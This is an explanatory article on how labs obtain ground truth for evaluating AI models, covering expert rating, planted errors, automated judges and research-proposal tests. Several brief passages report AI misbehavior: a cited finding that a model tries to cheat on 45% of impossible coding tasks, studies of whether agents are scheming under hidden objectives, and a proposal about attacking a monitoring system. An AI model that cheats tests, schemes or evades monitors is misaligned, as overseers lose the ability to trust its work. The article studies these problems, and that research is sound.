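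Other factors explain some of the difference. ChatGPT had more training than the critic, and a version with a similar amount of training to the critic's did worse than the critic on natural bugs too. The natural set also favored people, since a person had already found every bug in it. Neither set contained the errors that matter most for oversight, the ones that models make and people overlook.

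McAleese and colleagues looked for such errors separately. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless", and asked people to review the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second labeler re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. However, the reviewers could see the critique, so a false but persuasive complaint may have convinced some of them.

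Jan Leike, who worked on the OpenAI study, says in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that planting a flaw in an answer produces a labeled pair. Nobody has to know how good the original answer was, because the altered version is most likely worse. But he adds that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that making them natural is difficult.

*FindTheFlaws* combines both approaches. For the Diamond questions, GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions, and the validators revised most of them so that the errors would fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access. Each solution was supposed to have one clear first error. For a set of worked problems in mathematics, science and finance, GPT-4 corrupted correct solutions written by experts, and only 95 of 187 problems passed manual review. For questions about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban, the researchers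 had at least two experts mark every sentence of arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. This keeps the models' own errors but takes more work and leaves disagreements between experts. The two clinicians differed on a fifth of the sentences about surgery.

Knowing where the error is lets researchers check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. The best model in the study, o3, correctly identified the first error in 69% of the flawed Diamond solutions, but it scores 84% when it answers the Diamond questions itself, according to Vals AI. Asking models to find the error instead of the answer can therefore restore some of the headroom GPQA has lost. It did not do so on the medical set, where the best model identified the experts' objections in 80% of flawed arguments, against 34% for a single clinician.

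Planted errors also don't measure whether a critic's other complaints are valid. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, so a critic could score well by objecting to everything. They had raters score invented bugs and trivial complaints separately, which brought human judgment back into the metric. People can also plant only the mistakes they can think of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike those of people. Their example is a research agent that names a test for hidden motives "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model what it is being tested for.

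### Outcomes that become known later

For some tasks, a lab can get ground truth by waiting for the outcome. For example, a model predicts whether a bridge will have to close within a year, and the lab records the prediction and checks it a year later. No expert needs to know more than the model, so this source can keep working after models surpass everyone. To avoid the wait, the lab can use events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ends, provided that neither the model nor the labelers can look them up.

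Outcomes include luck, though, so it takes many of them to show which model is better. Suppose that each bridge has a 70% chance of closing. One model says 70% every time and another says 50%. A common penalty for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the bridge closes and 0 if it stays open. The expected penalties are

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

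for the first model and 0.25 for the second. The first is clearly better, but on a single bridge the difference in penalties has a standard deviation of about 0.18, more than four times the average advantage of 0.04. The lab would need around 84 independent bridges for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. It would also have to make sure that nobody acts on the forecasts, because a warning that leads to repairs may prevent the closure it predicted.

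For many important questions, outcomes come too late or do too much damage to serve as ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues recall that 19th-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could wait for that evidence, but a lab can't safely find out whether a powerful AI system is dangerous by releasing it and watching what happens.

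A program can sometimes provide the ground truth immediately. Epoch AI has collected open mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. Such problems can test models beyond human ability, and checking each answer takes few resources. However, this method only works for tasks with precise criteria for a correct answer, and a lab could train directly on the checker for those tasks. Withholding the checker from training, as a sandwiching experiment requires, is therefore as artificial as hiding a story from its readers.

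### A stronger or better-informed model

When expert judgment is too expensive, a stronger model can replace the experts, as the gold reward model did in Gao's experiment. It can grade thousands of answers overnight, so researchers can test many versions of a technique. But it has to be right where the model under test is wrong. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and the metric cannot detect the ones they share.

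The stand-in can also be a model of ordinary strength that is given more information. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to a problem and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the people who had written the solutions in 79% of the Diamond cases and 91% of the worked problems. The best models that saw only the flawed solution reached 69% and 87%, but the margins of error overlap, so the benefit of the extra information is uncertain. o3 disagreed with the writers on the remaining Diamond cases partly because it isn't always clear which error comes first, so a judge that scores 79% on them may have little room to improve.

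Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also replaced the labelers with weaker models so they could vary the gap in ability. An experiment with models in every role is cheap and easy to repeat, but it leaves out the human errors that the technique will eventually have to handle. Automatic grading adds the risk of a biased grader. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether a judge had described the same error as the expert, and they warn that it may favor some styles of explanation. A lab that relies on such a grader should have experts check a sample of its decisions.

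### Matching the source to the task

The table gives a source to try first for each kind of task.

| Task | Source of ground truth | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long document | People who read all of it | Little headroom, and a handicap that reading would cure |
| Medical or legal advice | At least two specialists per item | High cost, and specialists who defer to the model's answer |
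| Science and exam questions | Stored answers | Memorized answers, errors in the key, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Reviewing code or worked solutions | Planted errors, plus a set of natural ones | Unnatural errors, and critics that object to everything |
| Writing programs or solving open problems with checkable answers | Tests or a checking program | Faults that the tests do not cover |
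| Forecasts | Outcomes after the prediction | Luck, leaked results, and people who act on the forecast |
| Repeated trials while developing a technique | A stronger or better-informed model, with experts checking a sample | Mistakes that the two models share |
| Research conclusions and long-term plans | Specialists for now, and outcomes where waiting is safe | Mistakes common to the whole field |

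## Turning expert judgments into a score

A lab that relies on experts has to turn their opinions into a number it can compare across models. It has to decide what the experts will judge, recruit and test them, choose a format, collect independent ratings, settle disagreements, measure how often the experts agreed, and hold back some labeled items for a final test. It should get the early steps right the first time, because the same experts may not be available again. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executives' decisions, warns that newer models become harder to add as the organization loses access to the participating experts.

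### The question and the experts

If a lab asks only whether an answer is good, one expert may grade its accuracy and another its tone. For the bridge report, it's better to ask whether the full report supports the answer. The instructions should also cover borderline cases, such as an answer that correctly says trucks can't cross but gives the wrong reason.

Vague questions make experts disagree more. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied how physicians graded models' answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Physicians had separately tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. A lab can therefore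 prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but probably not most of it, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation.

OpenAI required the experts it recruited for GDPval, a test of professional work described below, to have at least four years' experience in their occupation. Applicants also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A quiz is especially useful if it tests how well applicants judge other people's work, since that is what they will be doing as experts.

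But stricter screening has limits. In HealthBench, which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to the case, with physicians who usually agree splitting over whether a particular answer met a particular criterion. Getting a second or third opinion on each case would probably help more than looking for better physicians.

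### Three formats

An *answer key* suits questions with one right answer, like the one about trucks. Of all the formats, it takes the least effort to reuse, because the experts do their work only once.

In a *blinded pairwise comparison*, experts see two pieces of work without knowing who produced them and choose the better one. In a sandwiching experiment, both could come from the same model, one with the technique and one without. Nobody has to define a perfect answer, but experts have to make new comparisons for each new model.

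With a *rubric*, experts write criteria for each item, and then people or a model check responses against them. As with an answer key, the experts do their main work once, and a rubric can score open-ended responses. But if a lab also trains on the rubric, it is no longer an independent measure.

### Blinded comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work of a professional, who typically needed several hours. At least three people reviewed every task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information provided.

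For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation ranked unlabeled work by models and people and explained their choices. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professional.

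The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the content alone, because editing it would have changed the work they were evaluating.

A win rate also doesn't show why one piece of work won. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and its win rate rose by five points when the researchers gave it a general prompt that mostly told it to check its files for formatting problems. A lab that cares mainly about accuracy should ask the experts about it separately.

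A win rate also doesn't show how much worse the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks where GPT-5 had lost. Most often, they judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3% of their ratings, and better than the professional's in 23%.

The researchers scored agreement between two ratings of the same sample as 1 if the ratings matched, 0 if they favored opposite sides, and 0.5 if only one was a tie. Experts averaged 70.8% agreement with each other. An automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts, after the researchers excluded 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably. The grader agreed with experts less on the work of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own output.

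By 2026, "GDPval score" could refer to several measurements. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 public tasks but has a panel of models compare the outputs, and reports a relative (Elo) rating. An earlier version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports a rubric score on 201 of the tasks instead of a win rate. Only the original GDPval has experts judge each model's work, so a lab would have to check the other two against expert judgments before treating them as aligned metrics.

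### Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medicine. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets it.

OpenAI also collected 60,896 physician judgments to check that grader. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a response and one of 34 widely applicable criteria. Nearly every case had exactly two physician judgments, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

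An agreement rate of 77.5% sounds better than it is, because 77% of all judgments were "met". Two physicians who gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree in

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65%

of cases. The real physicians covered only about 36% of the distance from there to perfect agreement. A lab should report a chance-corrected figure like this one alongside the raw rate, especially when one verdict is much more common.

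GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.709 on macro F1, which averages accuracy on the "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that disagreement among physicians limits this number more than any weakness of the grader does. GPT-4.1 may still not be as good a judge as a physician, because a single model may make the same mistake thousands of times, while different physicians' mistakes can partly cancel out.

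Agreement is much higher when the criteria are objective. *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, used GDPval's method to measure agreement on criteria such as computed values and required fields. Experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the automated grader 96.2% of the time. A lab could raise its agreement rate by using only such criteria, but it would no longer measure the parts of the task that call for expert judgment.

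The lab also has to combine the verdicts into a score. *GDP.pdf* (2026), which tests questions about professional documents, reports both a mean rubric score, the average share of criteria met, and a strict pass rate, the share of responses that meet every criterion. Suppose an answer about the bridge meets nine of ten criteria but wrongly says that trucks can cross. It gets 90% on the first measure and zero on the second. A strict pass rate is better when one mistake can ruin an answer, but it magnifies grading errors. If a grader judges each of 11 criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer will pass only 57% of the time.

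OpenAI released a successor in 2026, *HealthBench Professional*, which uses conversations physicians wrote while using ChatGPT for Clinicians. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. OpenAI selected the examples partly because they were difficult for its own current models. A low score therefore doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, and the selection may disadvantage OpenAI's models relative to others.

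OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also uses comparisons. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of both the physicians and older models. The announcement gives no agreement rate for the panel, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings would change with other physicians.

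### Independent ratings and adjudication

Experts should rate each item before they see anyone else's rating, including a machine's. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics and scores before they looked at automated ones. They then called the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time, yet the automated scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with their own, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Asking the graders only to approve the automated scores would have missed this weak correlation. The humans agreed with each other about as weakly, so the automated grader may have been no worse than another human grader.

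When two experts disagree, a third can read their explanations and decide. The lab should calculate agreement from the original ratings, because experts who have talked to each other will agree more often whether or not they have become more accurate. Borgohain and Mariathas also recommend keeping all the original labels. Otherwise, a model that agreed with one of two physicians looks the same as a model that both thought was wrong.

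In HealthBench, physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split over borderline ones. Deleting every disputed item would leave cleaner labels, but it would also make the test easier and might remove the cases where a technique makes a difference.

### From agreement to accuracy

An expert's agreement with a colleague gives some indication of how often either of them is right. Suppose that two experts each choose between two options and are independently right with probability r. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

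r² + (1 − r)²

If they agree 68% of the time, r is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. (Strictly, r = 0.2 gives the same result, so the lab needs some other reason to believe that its experts are right more often than not.)

Now let one such expert supply the gold labels. A model that is right with probability m matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, and its expected score is

rm + (1 − r)(1 − m) = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)m

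With r = 0.8, a perfect model scores 80%. This is the *noise ceiling*, a perfect model's expected score when the labels contain errors. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 56%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 62%. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6 because label errors multiply every difference by 2r − 1, which is 0.6 here.

A majority vote of three experts is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), or about 0.90 when r is 0.8.

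| Agreement of two experts | Accuracy of one expert, and noise ceiling | A true 10-point difference appears as | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70% | 4 points | 78% |
| 68% | 80% | 6 points | 90% |
| 82% | 90% | 8 points | 97% |

In GDPval, experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time, which would make a single expert right about 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, the automated grader, which agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, would be right about 74% of the time. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to an eight-point gap in accuracy. These figures are rough because GDPval allows ties and the formula does not.

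The derivation also fails if experts make the same mistakes. Suppose a misleading passage leads every expert to the wrong answer on 10% of the items, and each expert is independently right 80% of the time on the rest. Two experts will agree on 71% of all items, so the formula gives r = 0.83, but their real accuracy is 72%. A majority of three would reach 81% instead of the 92% that the formula predicts. Variation in item difficulty also raises the estimate, so an accuracy calculated from agreement is best read as an upper limit.

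The noise ceiling likewise assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. A model that learned to repeat the experts' errors could score above 80%. If a score exceeds the ceiling, the lab should check for shared mistakes before treating the score as a success.

### How many items, and which to hold back

Even with perfect labels, a small test gives an imprecise score. For a score p on n independent items, the 95% interval is approximately

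p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 92 items and a score of 60%, this gives about ±10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Comparing two models takes more items, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the true scores are 60% and 65% and the lab tests each model on a separate sample. The lab needs about 1,500 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same items usually reduces this number. If exactly one model is right on 20% of the items, about 620 shared items are enough.

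Label errors raise the required sample size again. When r is 0.8, the 5-point difference appears as 3 points, and separate samples would need about 4,250 items each. Using the majority vote of three experts would reduce this to about 2,400 items, but would require 7,200 labels instead of 4,250. A lab with plenty of items should therefore usually label more items once each, and add second labels on a subset to measure agreement. When items are expensive, as in GDPval, more labels per item make sense.

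Repeated labels don't count as additional items. If GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model were all independent, the margin on Claude's 47.6% would be about ±2.2 points. If the nine comparisons on each task merely repeated one another, it would be about ±6.6 points. The actual margin is between the two.

The lab should set aside a test portion before anyone sees results. Researchers then use the remaining items to choose prompts, adjust automated judges and compare versions of a technique. Suppose they try 20 equally good versions on 92 items and keep the one with the highest score. If the errors in the 20 scores are independent, the winner will look about 9 or 10 points better than it is. If all versions are scored on the same items, they share some of the error and the overestimate is smaller, but the lab still needs unused items to measure how good the winner is. All questions about the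 same document should go into the same portion, or the researchers will have tuned their technique on documents that appear in the test.

### Adding an automated judge

Few labs can afford thousands of expert labels for every model, so a common compromise is to have an automated judge score many answers and use a small number of expert labels to correct it. *Prediction-powered estimation* takes the judge's average score over many answers and adds the average difference, expert minus judge, on the answers that experts labeled.

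Suppose that a judge approves 78% of 2,000 answers. Experts label another 200, chosen at random, and the judge scores those as well:

| | Expert says right | Expert says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 116 | 36 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 40 |

On these 200 answers, the experts approve 62% and the judge approves 76%. The judge's approval rate is therefore 14 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 78% − 14 points = 64%. The correction removes the bias but saves hardly any expert work, because the 95% margin is about ±6.5 points, compared with ±6.7 from the 200 expert labels alone.

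A refined version weights the judge's scores by how useful they are, which gives a weight of about 0.54 in this example. The estimate becomes 63%, with a margin of ±5.8. The 200 expert labels are now as informative as about 267 would be without the judge, a modest gain given that the judge agrees with the experts 78% of the time.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how large the gain can be. However many answers the judge scores, it can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

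1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts on the model's answers. If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, but at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed one half. In that case the judge can do no better than double the expert labels.

To see where this limit comes from, suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and a judge agrees with the experts on 90. The judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, and using it is equivalent to having only 1.8 times as many expert labels. As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and the judge's own errors obscure a larger share of them.

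The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of expert labels, and an estimate that is correct on average. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for the prediction-powered method. They also tested then-recent models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below two, even for judges better than the model under test.

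A judge can exceed the limit when checking an answer is substantially easier than producing it, or when a lab has enough data to train a specialized judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make the expert labels up to four times as valuable. The limit also applies to human raters who are cheaper and less reliable than the experts, including the labelers in a sandwiching experiment. Once a model outperforms them, their ratings can at most double the value of the expert labels.

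Skipping the expert labels altogether is riskier. If a judge gets 84% of exam questions right and marks other models by its own answers, a perfect model would score 84% and an exact copy of the judge would score 100%. Dorner and colleagues found a similar distortion when they had GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on MMLU, grade artificially improved versions of Claude. A judge that agrees with expert labels 90% of the time can overrate one model by up to 10 points and underrate another by up to 10, so it may reverse the order of two models almost 20 points apart.

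*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects for the judge's mistakes by including its error rates in the estimate. If the judge approves a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, the average score it gives a model with true score b is tb + f(1 − b), which a lab can solve for b. The method can allow the judge's accuracy to differ between kinds of items. But t and f may change from one model to the next, and a lab that reuses old values will then get a biased score.

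### Choosing which items experts label

Before using a judge, a lab needs to measure how closely it matches the experts, which also requires expert labels. The usual approach is to label a random sample. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to pick a more representative sample.

First, the judge and several other models score every item, and the researchers calculate how strongly the judge's scores correlate with those of the others. They then draw 20 random subsets, each as large as they can afford to have labeled. They keep the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the full set, and experts label only those items. The method assumes that a subset that represents how the judge compares with other models also represents how it compares with people.

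Unell and colleagues tested this on four datasets with 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, or 75 combinations. With 5 to 50 labels, the average error in estimating the judge's reliability was 18.7% lower than with random samples. The method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, it needed 25 labels instead of 50 by one measure of reliability. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, that saves $1,041.67.

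Metric Match did better than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons when errors were averaged over 40 trials, but in only 53.8% of individual trials. A lab selects its sample once, so its chance of doing better than with a random sample is only slightly above even. The benefit was largest with very few labels and had mostly disappeared by 50.

Metric Match estimates how reliable the judge is, not how good the model is. A judge that scores every answer one point too high can still have a perfect rank correlation with the experts. Because the chosen items aren't a simple random sample, a lab also shouldn't reuse their labels for prediction-powered estimation as if they were. The lab needs a separate random sample to estimate the model's score.

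## Fuzzy tasks, where experts disagree or share a mistake

Experts can be wrong individually or as a group. Suppose that several researchers score a proposed research project from 1 to 5, and that researcher i gives it

Q + b + eᵢ

where Q is the proposal's true quality, b is an error that all of them share, and eᵢ is the researcher's own error, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. If their own errors are independent, the average score of k researchers has an expected squared error of

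b² + σ²/k

Suppose the proposal deserves a 2, but everyone in the field gives it an extra point because its topic is fashionable. With σ equal to 1, a single researcher is typically off by 1.41 points, an average of four by 1.12, and an average of a hundred by 1.00. Going from four researchers to a hundred removes nearly all the remaining noise, but the average is still about a point too high because all the researchers make the same error.

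The ratings also can't reveal b, the error the experts share, because it cancels out in the difference between two researchers' scores, e₁ − e₂. A lab can therefore estimate the noise from how much its experts disagree, but experts who agree perfectly may still all be wrong. Detecting a shared error requires other evidence, such as the outcome of the project.

Discussion mainly affects individual errors. A researcher who has misread the proposal will probably correct the score once a colleague points out the mistake. But a persuasive colleague can also pass on a mistake, turning an individual error into a shared one.

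### Shared errors in alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that human judgment is systematically wrong on many tasks in alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over this research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective.

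Some judgments in such an assessment are especially hard to check. For example, researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm, so they must use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from the results about the real system.

They also have to combine many results whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Nobody reviewing the papers one at a time would notice that they share this assumption. Suppose that scheming starts at even odds and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and all ten papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%.

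Researchers in other sciences share mistakes too, but later experiments often correct them. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the correction could come too late, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead a lab to release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to add to the problem, because agents with the same weights and training data will make related mistakes and may produce more research than people can review carefully.

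The argument is most convincing for claims about behavior that nobody can safely observe, and less convincing for alignment research as a whole, much of which can be tested quickly. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. People can supervise this measurement well because no honest solution can pass the tests. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that people can reliably judge some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, and that many errors by current models are easy to catch. Their historical example, the aether, shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often this happens. Whether experts share a mistake on a particular task is therefore an empirical question, and it can't be settled by measuring how much they agree.

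Bowkis and colleagues also consider better deliberation, such as the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's estimates and revise their own over several rounds, but they think better deliberation will probably not be enough. A later study of research proposals measured how much a similar procedure can achieve.

### TASTE

Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE* in August 2026 to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One was to test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully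 after working inside it than after only reading its specification.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them, working as two pairs, handled each question:

1. Each researcher read the three proposals alone and scored them from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions.
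2. The members of each pair discussed their disagreements, with 60 minutes for the same five questions.
3. Each researcher then revised their own ratings.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. The table shows how often the other pair agreed with the researcher about two proposals for the same question. Chance agreement would be 50%.

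| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper's main result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, reflects both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% over all preferences. Within the strong-confidence group it went from 59% to 68%, but this is based on only 76 preferences before discussion and 65 after, so chance could explain the difference. Confidence did become more informative after discussion. The gap in agreement between strongly and weakly confident researchers grew from 3 points to 22, perhaps because the researchers learned which of their opinions they could defend.

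Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the two partners' original scores, which should reduce independent noise. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for the confident researchers alone. They conclude that discussion adds information that the separate ratings lack. But with only 44 comparisons, the margin of error on the 57% is around 15 points.

Next, they kept only preferences where the researcher's scores differed by at least two points. This raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, but left just 18 comparisons. To get more pairs, they also compared proposals written for different questions, which the common 1-to-5 scale made possible. Often no outside researcher had rated both proposals in one of these pairs, so they drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. For these pairs, the two-point rule raised agreement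 from 64% to 79%.

The filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times, which reduced the set to 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The gold label for each pair is the preference of one strongly confident researcher. Outside researchers agreed with 77% of these labels on the 85 pairs where their scores were not tied.

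The team recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, classify the main cause of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
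| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A conversation or a clearer text can resolve misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which together with the unclear instructions account for 37% of the disagreements. The different expectations are about facts, so an experiment might settle them, but an hour of discussion usually can't. The different weights need not be errors. In one discussion about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), one researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other and kept their rankings. In such a case, the formula's single true quality Q does not exist until someone decides how much weight to give novelty.

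### What 77% agreement means

Baig and colleagues present the 77% agreement rate as an estimate of expert researchers' accuracy. But nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know which ones would have produced better research. If the researchers' errors were independent, 77% agreement would imply that each was right about 87% of the time, by the formula in the previous section. If the researchers all overrate proposals that use familiar methods, their accuracy could be lower at the same rate of agreement.

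The 77% agreement figure also applies only to the clearer cases. After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They were strongly confident about 65 of these, and in 19 of the 65 they scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Agreement over all 353 was 49%, so TASTE can't show how well a model, or a researcher, handles an ordinary choice between two proposals. The filters used only the labeling researcher's own confidence and scores, so they did not select for agreement directly. However, Baig and colleagues checked the filters' effect on the same data, which could make the 77% somewhat optimistic.

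One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels, so that person's tastes strongly influence the test. Four proposals also appear ten times each, and agreement on the 52 pairs without them was about 70%. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most outside ratings favored the proposal that the gold label marks as worse.

The best of the 19 models in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the gold labels, and Kimi K3 matched 59%. This is weak evidence of research judgment, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score around 60%. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% with more time to reason is more encouraging, although this result comes from the same pairs.

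The models also shared a mistake. Raters and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Even so, 16 of the 19 models did worse than chance on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, averaging about 29% accuracy. The models' explanations were often about how well the proposals answered the question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question from five leading models, accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 points. A majority vote among the 19 models would probably have kept the mistake, because most of them made it.

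TASTE is thus a reasonable test of whether a model can predict which of two proposals a confident researcher will prefer after discussing them with a colleague. A lab could use such a model to save researchers' time. To claim that the model recognizes good research, the lab would also need evidence that the researchers themselves recognize it.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Some questions can't be settled by an experiment or a later outcome, such as whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall, is the right moral theory. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question *conceptual* if it has no accessible answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by arguing about it. They propose that experts rate the arguments instead of the conclusions.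 People who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is irrelevant to a version that covers only finite cases.

Each item in the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset pairs a position with a critique of it. One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only states what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the experts rated it between 0.95 and 1. They could give these ratings without settling whether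 facts can ever imply moral conclusions.

The rubric has seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. *Centrality* is how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false. *Strength* is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims. A critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes about a quarter of the position (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). A critique can often be read as either a weak attack on an important claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so the researchers compare only the product of the two scores. The other dimensions are correctness, clarity, irrelevant content, focus on a single issue, and overall quality.

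To find out how much experts disagree under this rubric, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the results. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a specific argument, not because others disagreed. The discussion brought most of the large disagreements down to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. Raters sometimes agreed on how strong a critique was even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

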